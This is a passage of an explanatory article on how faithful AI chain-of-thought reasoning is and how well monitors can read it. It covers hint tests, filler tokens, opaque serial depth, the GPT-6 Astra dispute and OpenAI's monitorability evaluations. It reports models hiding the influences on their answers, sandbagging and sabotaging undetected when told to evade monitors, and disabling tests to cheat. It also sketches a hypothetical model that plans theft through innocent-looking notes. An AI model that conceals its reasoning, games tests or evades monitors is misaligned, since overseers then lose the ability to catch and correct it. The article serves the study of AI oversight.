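| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| MMLU (mixed exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its chain of thought for algebra questions but very little for easy science questions. Heavier dependence didn't always mean a larger gain in accuracy. On the logic questions, the chain often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

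Larger models also relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger model can already answer more of the questions without help, not because it is more deceitful. They checked this with sums of varying length. Reliance on the chain fell as models grew and as the sums got easier, as their explanation predicts.

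nostalgebraist objects to the edits themselves. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a person who is asked which language people mostly speak in Paris, and whose voice a machine then takes over. The person hears themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine switches off just before the last word. If the person says "French", the experimenter records an unfaithful explanation, although the person has only refused to repeat a falsehood that somebody put in their mouth.

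The objection is strong when the model ignores an edit on an easy question, because a model that corrects an inserted mistake might have been relying on its own, correct version of the step. It is much weaker when the answer changes with the edit. When the television answer followed the altered figure, the model must have been using the text, despite the concern about consistency. So these tests are better at showing that a chain mattered than at showing that it didn't.

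*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether editing a model's thinking changes its answer and whether the model discloses the influence. The inserted fragments gave a reason to leave out something the answer would normally include. One was an instruction to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and a more extreme one was a declaration of hatred for humans. The fragments influenced the output, and the models didn't disclose them. The Paris objection applies here too, since the model didn't come up with the reason it failed to report.

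### Dots, counting and the wrong maze

Lanham and colleagues tested two ways a chain of thought might help a model regardless of its meaning. The first is that the exact wording holds a hidden code, which a paraphrase should destroy. They had another model reword the beginnings of chains without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed about the same. The second is that the benefit comes from the extra forward passes alone, in which case a row of dots should work as well as reasoning. They replaced the chains with rows of dots of various lengths, and accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets of questions.

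The result about dots is out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave 13 recent models arithmetic and four-digit multiplication problems, with the numbers from 1 to 100 inserted between the question and the answer. Many of the models became more accurate, and Gemini 3 and Claude Opus gained the most. GPT-5.5 improved from 98.5 to 100 per cent on multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that smaller models can benefit too, with gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

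The effect doesn't require training for reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found it in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had gone through reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The filler had to come after the question. This makes sense because each position in a transformer can use only what comes before it, so the computation at dots placed before the question can't use the question.

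Each dot gives the network another column of computation to work on the question. But every dot is the same, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer as "21" does in the greatest-common-divisor example. The dots make a forward pass wider without making it deeper, a point nostalgebraist draws from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), which trained models to use filler. They can help a model do more things at once, but a long series of dependent steps still needs real words.

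Text that looks like reasoning about the problem can also help a model even when it is wrong. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Before giving the path, the models wrote out a trace in the style of A\*, a standard search algorithm. Each line has a precise meaning, such as adding a particular square to the list of places to explore, so a program can check every line, which nobody can do for ordinary prose.

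Models that learned from correct traces solved more mazes than models that learned only from the answers, but they often wrote an invalid trace before giving a correct path. Models trained on traces from different mazes, unrelated to the problem being solved, did about as well as those trained on correct traces. *Position* (2025), which argues against calling such text "thinking", suggests that the benefit may come from having a consistent pattern to fit, regardless of what the pattern means.

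A drop in accuracy after deleting a chain doesn't show that the model reasons in the way the chain describes, although people often infer that it does. The maze models would also do worse without their traces, even though those traces could describe a search of a different maze. However, these models learned a rigid format from tens of thousands of examples, and their traces contained little beyond that format. In the television question, a general-purpose model used the content of a particular sentence, including the number in it. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change what a step means and see whether the answer changes to match.

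### Contradictions that nobody planted

Hints and edits are both artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithfulness using ordinary questions instead. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, and made similar comparisons of dates and places. A model that answers "no" to both questions must be wrong once, and if it does so consistently, its stated reasons can't fully explain its answers.

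For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered "no" to both a question and its reverse, using arguments that each look passable alone. When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned correctly that the Northern Hemisphere isn't south of the Southern, and answered "no" 198 times out of 200. When asked the reverse, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered "no" 126 times out of 200.

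The researchers used 4,834 pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met all of these conditions:

- accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points
- the model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" by at least 5 points across all questions of that type
- the version it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning

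By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5 per cent of pairs, R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small thinking budget, on 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. Preference training (RLHF), which encourages agreeable answers, can't be the full explanation, because the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 3.25 per cent, compared with 2.09 per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

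Rewording a question might also change which facts the model recalls, so the chain could accurately report reasoning based on wrong information. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the model's bias towards an answer in its activations before the reasoning began. Their paper also describes models that reach the answer to a hard mathematics problem through an illogical step, which they present as rigorous but call illogical when asked about it separately.

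Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 0.04 per cent is compatible with its mentioning only a quarter of its hints, because the two figures have different denominators. Chen and colleagues divided by the cases where a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs they asked about. The 0.04 per cent figure therefore combines how often a bias decides the answer with how often the chain hides that bias. It also misses any unfaithful chain that doesn't lead to a contradiction. The low rate means that this bias seldom decides Claude's answers, but it is little evidence of what Claude would write if it did.

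### Hints that take work to use

Chen and colleagues used only hints that can be read at a glance. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple hint with an arithmetic expression that the model had to evaluate to find which option the hint pointed to. The Gemini models tested often followed the simple hint without saying so. They followed the complex one barely more often than chance, and when they did, the arithmetic often appeared in the chain of thought.

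METR ran a more thorough test in the same paper as the GPQA rerun. It used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than one option in four, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then gave the right answer when shown a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The researchers wrote 131 clues, ranging from a bare statement of the answer to a brainteaser inside an email exchange. They measured how often a model could solve each clue without writing anything, and counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought if that rate was at most 1 per cent.

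METR also distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one only requires it to show every major step of working the clue out. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 to 16 and answer 23. This fails the strict standard because it gives a false account of where the numbers came from, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows all of the arithmetic.

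Even on complex clues, the models didn't reliably meet the strict standard. On the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue required a chain of thought, and wasn't certain that those three were real. A separate model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to use without written reasoning, since a correct answer without a worked solution is suspicious whether or not the chain of thought explains it.

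These figures probably make the models look better than they are. Without encouragement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use them. A model told to use a clue is probably less likely to leave it out of its reasoning. The runs without clues also had different prompts and easier problems, which may have made them easier to distinguish from the runs with clues.

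Dhoot and colleagues repeated the comparison between simple and complex hints on their eleven models. For most of them, the rate of following hints without acknowledging them fell close to the baseline when the hints were complex. GPT-5.5, for example, dropped from 38 points above the baseline with simple hints to 5 with complex ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints quite often, but almost always said so. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points above the baseline, and it was given a different kind of complex hint from the other models.

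Some of that drop may have a less reassuring cause than models being unable to decode complex hints silently. Spelling out a hint may also make a model less likely to follow it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Models also differ in which hints they need to work out in writing. Most of the eleven models were much better at multiplying long numbers with a chain of thought, but for Opus 4.8 it added at most 12 percentage points of accuracy. A developer who establishes that a task forces one model to write out its reasoning therefore can't assume the same of its successor.

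Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out how they decoded puzzle-like hints that they could have solved silently. Korbak and colleagues would call this a propensity to reason in writing, and it helps an overseer only as long as models keep doing it.

### What silence is worth to an overseer

An overseer can use the mention rate to judge how far to trust a chain that doesn't mention a hint. In the earlier example, the hint decided 220 of 1,000 answers, so before reading a chain, the overseer should think there is a 22 per cent chance that the hint decided its answer. The calculations here assume that chains mention the hint only when it decided the answer. If a quarter of the 220 affected chains mention the hint, 945 chains don't mention it, and 165 of those are affected. The chance that the hint decided the answer in one of these chains is still 17 per cent. If nine in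 ten of the affected chains mention it, only 22 of the 802 chains that don't are affected, and the chance is under 3 per cent.

If a model mentions simple influences as rarely as Chen and colleagues found Claude did, its failure to mention one is almost no evidence that the influence was absent. None of the replies refutes this. But the rate of mention varies between tests (R1's was 39 per cent in one and 75 per cent in another), so an overseer who wants to do this calculation needs a figure for the particular model and kind of influence.

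The low rates at which models mention the hint don't establish that the rest of the chain is false or has no effect on the answer, since a chain can omit the hint and still determine the answer. They also don't show that models intend to conceal the hint, because counting mentions can't distinguish hiding it from simply leaving it out. The rates alone therefore can't establish Anthropic's claim that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes".

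METR distinguishes behaviour that takes little thought from behaviour that a model has to work out in writing. A model can mark down a job applicant for belonging to a protected group, or tell a user what they want to hear, without writing anything about it, so its chain of thought may well look innocent. But to plan how to plant a hidden flaw in a large program, current models, at least, would need to reason in writing.

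## Reasoning that is never written down

METR's conclusion about planting hidden flaws holds only while models need to write out the planning this requires. The more reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the more even the best reader of its chain of thought could miss.

In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a model that can do only one division per forward pass has to write down the remainders 147 and 21, so a reader can follow its work. If a model can do all three divisions in a single pass, it can write only "21". The text would look the same whether the model did the divisions, remembered the answer or copied it from a note in the prompt.

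In Greenblatt's tests of combining facts, models that didn't write down their reasoning reached their limit at about three hops. But the tests covered only particular models and one kind of question, so they don't show how much a better-trained model with the same architecture could do.

### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure of how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They represent a system's computation as a graph, with an arrow from each result to the operations that use it. Some points in the graph are "interpretable bottlenecks", where information takes a form that people can read, such as a written token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the graph that avoids every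 bottleneck.

In an ordinary transformer, attention can carry unwritten computation from one position in the text to a later one, but each step also moves up a layer. A chain of these steps therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the text is.

Redwood Research turned this definition into a number that a developer can calculate. To decide what counts as a step, it represents the network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes two 32-bit values and produces one. A system has a depth of at most *D* if some circuit of no more than 10²⁶ gates computes essentially the same function with no opaque path longer than *D*. (Other reasonable choices of these two numbers would mostly make no real difference.) For a standard transformer, the result is roughly

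> depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ *w*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17)

where *w* is the network's width, meaning how many numbers it holds for each position in the text, *n* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets round up. The logarithms are there because a gate combines only two values. Adding up 8 numbers in pairs takes three rounds, and adding up 8,192 takes thirteen.

The developer also has to decide which tokens count as readable. Redwood's rule is fairly permissive and has three conditions. The model must first have learned to imitate media that people understand, including code and images. Its output must use only the symbols it learned that way, apart from a few with a fixed meaning, such as the marker for the end of a text. And nobody may have directly altered the model so that it treats those symbols as some other kind of data. A model that reads several candidate tokens blended into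 one input fails this test, as does one that researchers have strongly trained to encode its own activations as text.

Under Redwood's definition, a model's chain of thought still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even with a harsh length penalty and even if the text becomes illegible. The lantern chain from the coat question would therefore count as readable, and o3's "marinade" counts too. Redwood accepts this because it wants a measure that separates today's models from much deeper designs, without having to decide how much training it takes before a model's English no longer counts as English. The measure shows how often a model's reasoning must pass through text, but not whether anyone can understand that text.

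### Three designs compared

Suppose a network has 60 layers and a width of 8,192, and processes texts of up to 131,072 tokens. Each layer takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. The table applies Redwood's formula to this network and to versions that reuse their own internal state.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, writing a token after each pass | 60 × 86 = 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, running the 60 layers twice per token | 2 × 5,160 = 10,320 |
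| Looped transformer, running them 20 times per token | 20 × 5,160 = 103,200 |
| Internal vectors passed along for 1,000 steps before any token | 1,000 × 5,160 = 5,160,000 |

The ordinary model can also carry out 5,160,000 steps in sequence by writing a thousand tokens, but at least once every 5,160 steps, its work has to pass through a token that an overseer can see. Making the model bigger in the usual ways raises this limit slowly. Doubling the width adds four steps per layer, for a total of 5,400, and doubling the length of the text adds one per layer.

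A looped transformer, which developers also describe as having recurrent depth, sends the output of its layers back through the same layers before it produces a token. This adds depth without the extra parameters that more layers would normally require. To explain the appeal, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) cites Google's *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), in which a network of *k* layers run *L* times performed nearly as well as an ordinary network with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks.

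Looping is therefore a matter of degree. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as building 120 layers, and nobody regards a 120-layer transformer as a new kind of danger. But a developer can keep adding loops without building a larger network, and some designs let the number of loops vary between tokens. For those designs, Redwood thinks the most important figure is the greatest depth the model uses in practice.

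In the last row, the model stops writing tokens for a while and feeds the vector from the end of one pass back in as the next input, as in COCONUT, a method from Meta. A vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 131,072 bits, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries less than 18.

Training also acts on vectors differently from tokens. The usual training method can trace an error back through a vector, but not through the discrete choice of a token, so it can adjust the vector to make it more useful for the next pass. Redwood worries that these adjustments need not correspond to anything a person could put into words. Reinforcement learning on tokens, by contrast, mostly searches among outputs derived from ordinary text.

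Redwood says that no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that it would be surprised if a closed model had more than twice that depth. The network looped twice is well within this range, the one looped 20 times is far above it, and the one that passes vectors is above it by a factor of more than a hundred.

The same counting works for groups of models. Agents that exchange messages or save notes in English are no deeper than a single agent. If they share internal vectors instead, the depth grows with the longest chain of vectors. A developer can calculate this depth from the design and intended use before training starts, whereas behavioural tests require a finished model.

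The formula can also mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of operations that take many steps in sequence but do very little work, which Redwood regards as a flaw in its own definition. Redwood considers Kimi K3's high score somewhat more worrying, because it comes from a real change in how the model processes text. The formula doesn't detect when agents that are already deeply recurrent switch from text to vectors in their messages to each other, and Redwood offers a separate measure for that case.

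Even an exact measure of how much reasoning a model can do in a single pass would limit only each silent stretch, not the whole plan. A model secretly planning to move money out of an account could write down harmless facts, such as the bank's opening hours and the account balance, and work out silently what to do with them. The next pass can use those notes, so the plan could be much longer than anything the model could manage in a single pass. An overseer is safer when the plan requires the model to write down an intermediate result that is itself incriminating.

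### What OpenAI measured

A model's depth limits how much it can do silently, but two models with the same limit can differ greatly in how much they actually do. The November 2026 study by OpenAI examines how much models do silently and how well they control what they write. This matters to OpenAI in practice because it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. So far, it has relied on the chain of thought as well as on actions and activations.

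OpenAI reports no-CoT capability as a time horizon. A model has a no-CoT time horizon of ten minutes if, without first writing out its reasoning, it correctly answers about half of the problems that take a skilled person ten minutes. To measure CoT controllability, a tester might ask a model to solve problems without using a certain word in its reasoning and count how often it complies.

Better pretraining and some architecture changes raise the first measure, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise the second. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that further training after pretraining made it less controllable, which was good news for overseers. But in September, Tomek Korbak, who worked on both monitorability and the November study at OpenAI, said that controllability had risen during the reinforcement learning of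 GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship model, although it hadn't done so for earlier models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that one reason is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

Model-generated data might simply pass on an earlier model's ability to shape its reasoning on request, just as R1's filtered chains passed on a conversational style. This is only a guess, and text from a model with little of that control might have the opposite effect.

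OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, and each can overstate or understate how hard a model is to monitor. A model with a high no-CoT capability might still write everything out from habit, and a model that can avoid a word when asked might never try to hide anything. A model could also score low on both and still be hard to monitor because its words have changed their meanings. High scores on both are more worrying than a high score on one, because a model that doesn't need to write something down and can choose what it writes is able to leave it out.

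### Better prediction, less need to write

The pretraining result is especially awkward, because it concerns the thing that pretraining is for. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it, then over *N* tokens

> perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

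*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous writer draganover (December 2026), collects evidence that a pretrained model's perplexity strongly predicts how much the finished model can do without a chain of thought. On this account, each improvement in a model's predictions also makes it harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

One reason to expect this is that pretraining allows the network one forward pass for each token. When a textbook states a problem and prints the answer on the next line, the network can predict that answer well only by remembering it or by working it out within the pass. People often leave some of their thinking out of what they write, and a model that gets better at predicting the text that follows such a gap has probably got better at doing some of the missing thinking.

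The correlation alone can't establish this, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, and may have more layers. The correlation is still useful for forecasting, since developers will probably keep making models larger and better at prediction at the same time.

OpenAI's published perplexity figures allow a rough check on timing. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents the company's measurements and proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and agree on safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2's perplexity was little better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Most of the progress in between came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

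If perplexity drives no-CoT capability, pretraining should have improved that capability little in OpenAI's models before GPT-5.3 and much more afterwards. Astra belongs to the later period, so it should need less written reasoning even with an ordinary architecture. The curve is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, which can shift the score, and because its held-out test sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

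A developer can more easily decide not to loop a model's layers than decide not to improve its prediction, because much of a model's general ability comes from better prediction. An industry-wide limit on perplexity, which Pachocki's proposal could eventually support, would slow the resulting growth in silent reasoning as a side effect. But draganover notes that changes to the architecture can raise no-CoT capability further, so developers could stay within such a limit and still build models that write down less of their reasoning.

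### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". The report alarmed many safety researchers, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). These researchers have long worried about what they call neuralese, which is reasoning that a model does internally in a form people can't reliably understand.

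Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the tests of combined facts, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt noted that the amount of recurrence seemed limited and that Astra probably still depended on written reasoning. The bigger worry was that once a company got looped layers to work, it might keep adding loops until the model did nearly all of its reasoning internally.

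Pachocki replied that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that this didn't deny the use of recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to the same reply. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's account. According to Mills, OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this wasn't intentional. OpenAI has therefore confirmed a limit on Astra's depth, but the claim about how Astra reaches that depth still depends on the anonymous source.

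If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, it is far from the worst case in the last row of the table, a design a thousand times deeper than its ordinary counterpart. Astra would still have to write a lot down to solve a long problem.

Twice the depth of GPT-4 could still be a large change. Redwood estimates that even a doubling through looping would equal years of normal growth, because ordinary transformers have been getting deeper so slowly. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of steps. They also can't tell whether Pachocki was describing Astra's maximum depth or its usual depth.

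OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

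When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI asked for the evasion in most of these tests, and in general Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concludes from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That seems a bit optimistic, because harmless notes can support a plan that the model never states, as in the bank example.

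### What made Astra harder to monitor?

Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in the architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter reasoning. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese version of the article, summarizes the argument that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. In OpenAI's previous family of models, Luna used 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, but nobody concluded that Sol's reasoning was harder to interpret.

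This is a good reason not to treat a short chain as a sign of concealment, but it doesn't fully explain why Astra is harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a finding from the system card that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor could see the full context. If Astra were harder to monitor only because it wrote less, the gap should mostly have disappeared at similar output lengths.

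Redwood considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. OpenAI's November study makes this more plausible, since it found that some changes to the architecture improve no-CoT reasoning, but it doesn't show that they account for much of the change in Astra. Better pretraining would also have increased what the model could do without writing out its reasoning, and the rise in controllability during reinforcement learning may have had a separate cause.

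OpenAI is in the best position to find out. It could train two smaller models on the same data to the same perplexity, one with looped layers and one without, and compare how much each could do without writing out its reasoning. It could then put both through the same reinforcement learning and see whether their controllability rose equally. If the two models gave similar results in both comparisons, Korbak's explanation would look much stronger.

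Other companies have reasons to try looping whatever the answer is. According to a brokerage note in 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu has made effective depth a scaling priority and has finished some early experiments. Pachocki said the reply about GPT-4 was meant to keep confused reporting from setting off a race into unmonitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-authored the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability and to consider how their decisions affect it.

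## What a monitor can catch by reading the reasoning

A developer measures how monitorable a model is by running a monitor on behaviour the developer already understands and counting the monitor's mistakes. The monitor is usually another language model. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors when they train, test and deploy AI systems.

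The developer tells the monitor what to look for and gives it a record of the run, which may contain the model's actions (such as commands and file edits), its messages, its chain of thought, or all of these. Suppose a coding model has to fix a bug, and its only change is to switch off the failing test. A monitor that sees only the change can't tell whether the model cheated or the test was out of date. The chain of thought may show which happened. The model might have written "This test covers a currency the shop dropped last year", which would be a good reason for the change, or "I can't find the bug, but nobody will miss this test", which would show that it cheated.

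The monitor then rates how suspicious the run looks, and the developer decides what level of suspicion triggers a response. That response may be an automatic safeguard or a review by a person, according to the AI Security Institute's primer. OpenAI monitors complete records of GPT-6 Astra's internal tool use, including its chains of thought, and the system pages staff who can stop the work.

The good reason about the currency could also be made up, like the false net rise of 5 per cent in the coat question. So a developer can't assume a monitor works just because its verdicts sound sensible.

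### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can miss a run in which the model cheated or flag one in which it didn't. Lowering the threshold for flagging a run reduces misses but adds false alarms.

Simple accuracy is a poor way to score a monitor. Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 honest runs. It is right about 895 runs, or 89.5 per cent. A monitor that never flags anything would score higher, at 95 per cent, despite catching none of the cheating.

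OpenAI plots its results on a scale called G-mean². The G-mean is a standard measure in machine learning. It is the geometric mean of two rates, which is the square root of their product, so its square is just the product:

> G-mean² = share of cheating runs flagged × share of honest runs cleared

The monitor in the example gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The table compares it with some useless monitors on the same 1,000 runs.

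| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs cleared | Accuracy | G-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 80% | 90% | 89.5% | 0.72 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The score is the chance that the monitor would correctly judge both a randomly chosen cheating run and a randomly chosen honest run. It doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so a developer can compare tests in which models cheat often with tests in which they rarely do.

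For the same reason, the score is a poor guide to how much work a monitor will create. Suppose the same monitor reads 100,000 runs, and the model cheated in 100 of them. It catches 80 of those but also flags 9,990 honest runs, so a reviewer would read about 126 flagged runs for each one in which the model cheated. Another monitor might catch only 72 of the 100 but clear 99.9 per cent of the honest runs. It would also score 0.72, with about 100 false alarms. Most developers would prefer the second monitor for everyday use, though they might choose the first to guard against something catastrophic.

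### Finding out the right answer independently

Counting a monitor's mistakes requires knowing what the model actually did. In its December 2025 work, OpenAI used three methods to determine this, across 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total.

Intervention evaluations work like the hint tests described earlier. They measure whether a monitor can tell why a model's behaviour changed, while many other tests cover only whether the model did something wrong. In the coat question, for example, the monitor would have to tell from the reasoning that the professor's note made the model answer C.

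Process evaluations use tasks with few valid routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that needs one of a few theorems. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is a small example. The model could use the repeated division described earlier, or it could split both numbers into primes, 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, and multiply the ones they share. The monitor can tell that the model used division if the chain of thought contains the remainder 147, but not if it contains only "21", because both routes give that answer.

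Researchers can use outcome-property evaluations when they can reliably measure something about the result. For example, in a coding task they may be able to tell whether the model exploited a flaw in the grading. The monitor then has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions. If nobody can complete the task honestly, the measurement is easy, because any apparent success must be cheating.

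The suite covers ordinary problem solving as well as flattery, bias and misconduct such as lying. Ordinary tasks will matter more as models improve, because a model that seldom misbehaves gives a monitor few cases to catch. OpenAI says nobody yet knows how well scores on ordinary tasks predict real failures.

### What reading the reasoning added

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable at the time. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

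The clearest exception was the Scruples evaluation, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about flattery. Monitorability there was very low, which fits METR's point that a model can flatter a user without writing anything about it.

OpenAI found that models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. It changed how much effort the model put into reasoning, which is closer to a controlled experiment on length. Chen and colleagues found that chains which omitted a hint were longer than chains which mentioned it, but they compared different chains from the same model, and the longer ones may have come from harder questions, where the model mentioned hints less often.

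A monitor can also improve by reasoning for longer. When OpenAI tested many monitors on GPT-5 Thinking, the larger and more capable ones generally did better, as did those that reasoned more. When monitoring another model, o4-mini, extra reasoning helped more if the monitor could read the chain of thought than if it could see only the actions and answer. A weaker model overseeing a stronger one can therefore partly make up the difference by reasoning for longer.

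The researchers also asked the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with its original reasoning still in context. The monitor then read both the old and new chains of thought. This improved detection, especially when the model had originally reasoned little, and asking repeatedly improved it further. Showing the monitor only the model's reply to the question helped less. OpenAI concludes that models reveal more in their reasoning than in their answers.

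These results are preliminary, and a model's later account of its work can be wrong, as Claude's was when it explained how it had done addition. Still, a developer can keep the overhead low by asking follow-up questions only about runs that need a closer look.

### More reinforcement learning and larger models

OpenAI had reasons besides length limits to fear that reinforcement learning would make models harder to monitor. A model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in a low reward, even if nobody grades the reasoning itself. The text may also drift because each training update is noisy.

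None of this had much effect in two of OpenAI's large training runs, where monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI acknowledges that two runs are little evidence, and other researchers have found that the early rise depends on the training data. The result is also a year old, and Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of OpenAI's earlier models.

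To study the effect of model size, the researchers pretrained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much computing power as the smallest. All the models then received reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it has more opportunity to work something out in its activations. But a small model may use its chain of thought badly, so it wasn't obvious beforehand how size would affect monitoring.

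To separate the effect of size from that of ability, the researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models at settings where they did equally well on standard tests. They found that a small model reasoning at length could often match a large model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a large model solves 60 per cent of a set of problems at low effort. A developer with more computing power available could let it reason for longer and solve 66 per cent, or switch to a small model that reasons for much longer and solves 63 per cent. The small model is easier to monitor, and OpenAI calls the 3 points lost by choosing it a "monitorability tax". The company says developers may have to accept this loss as the stakes rise.

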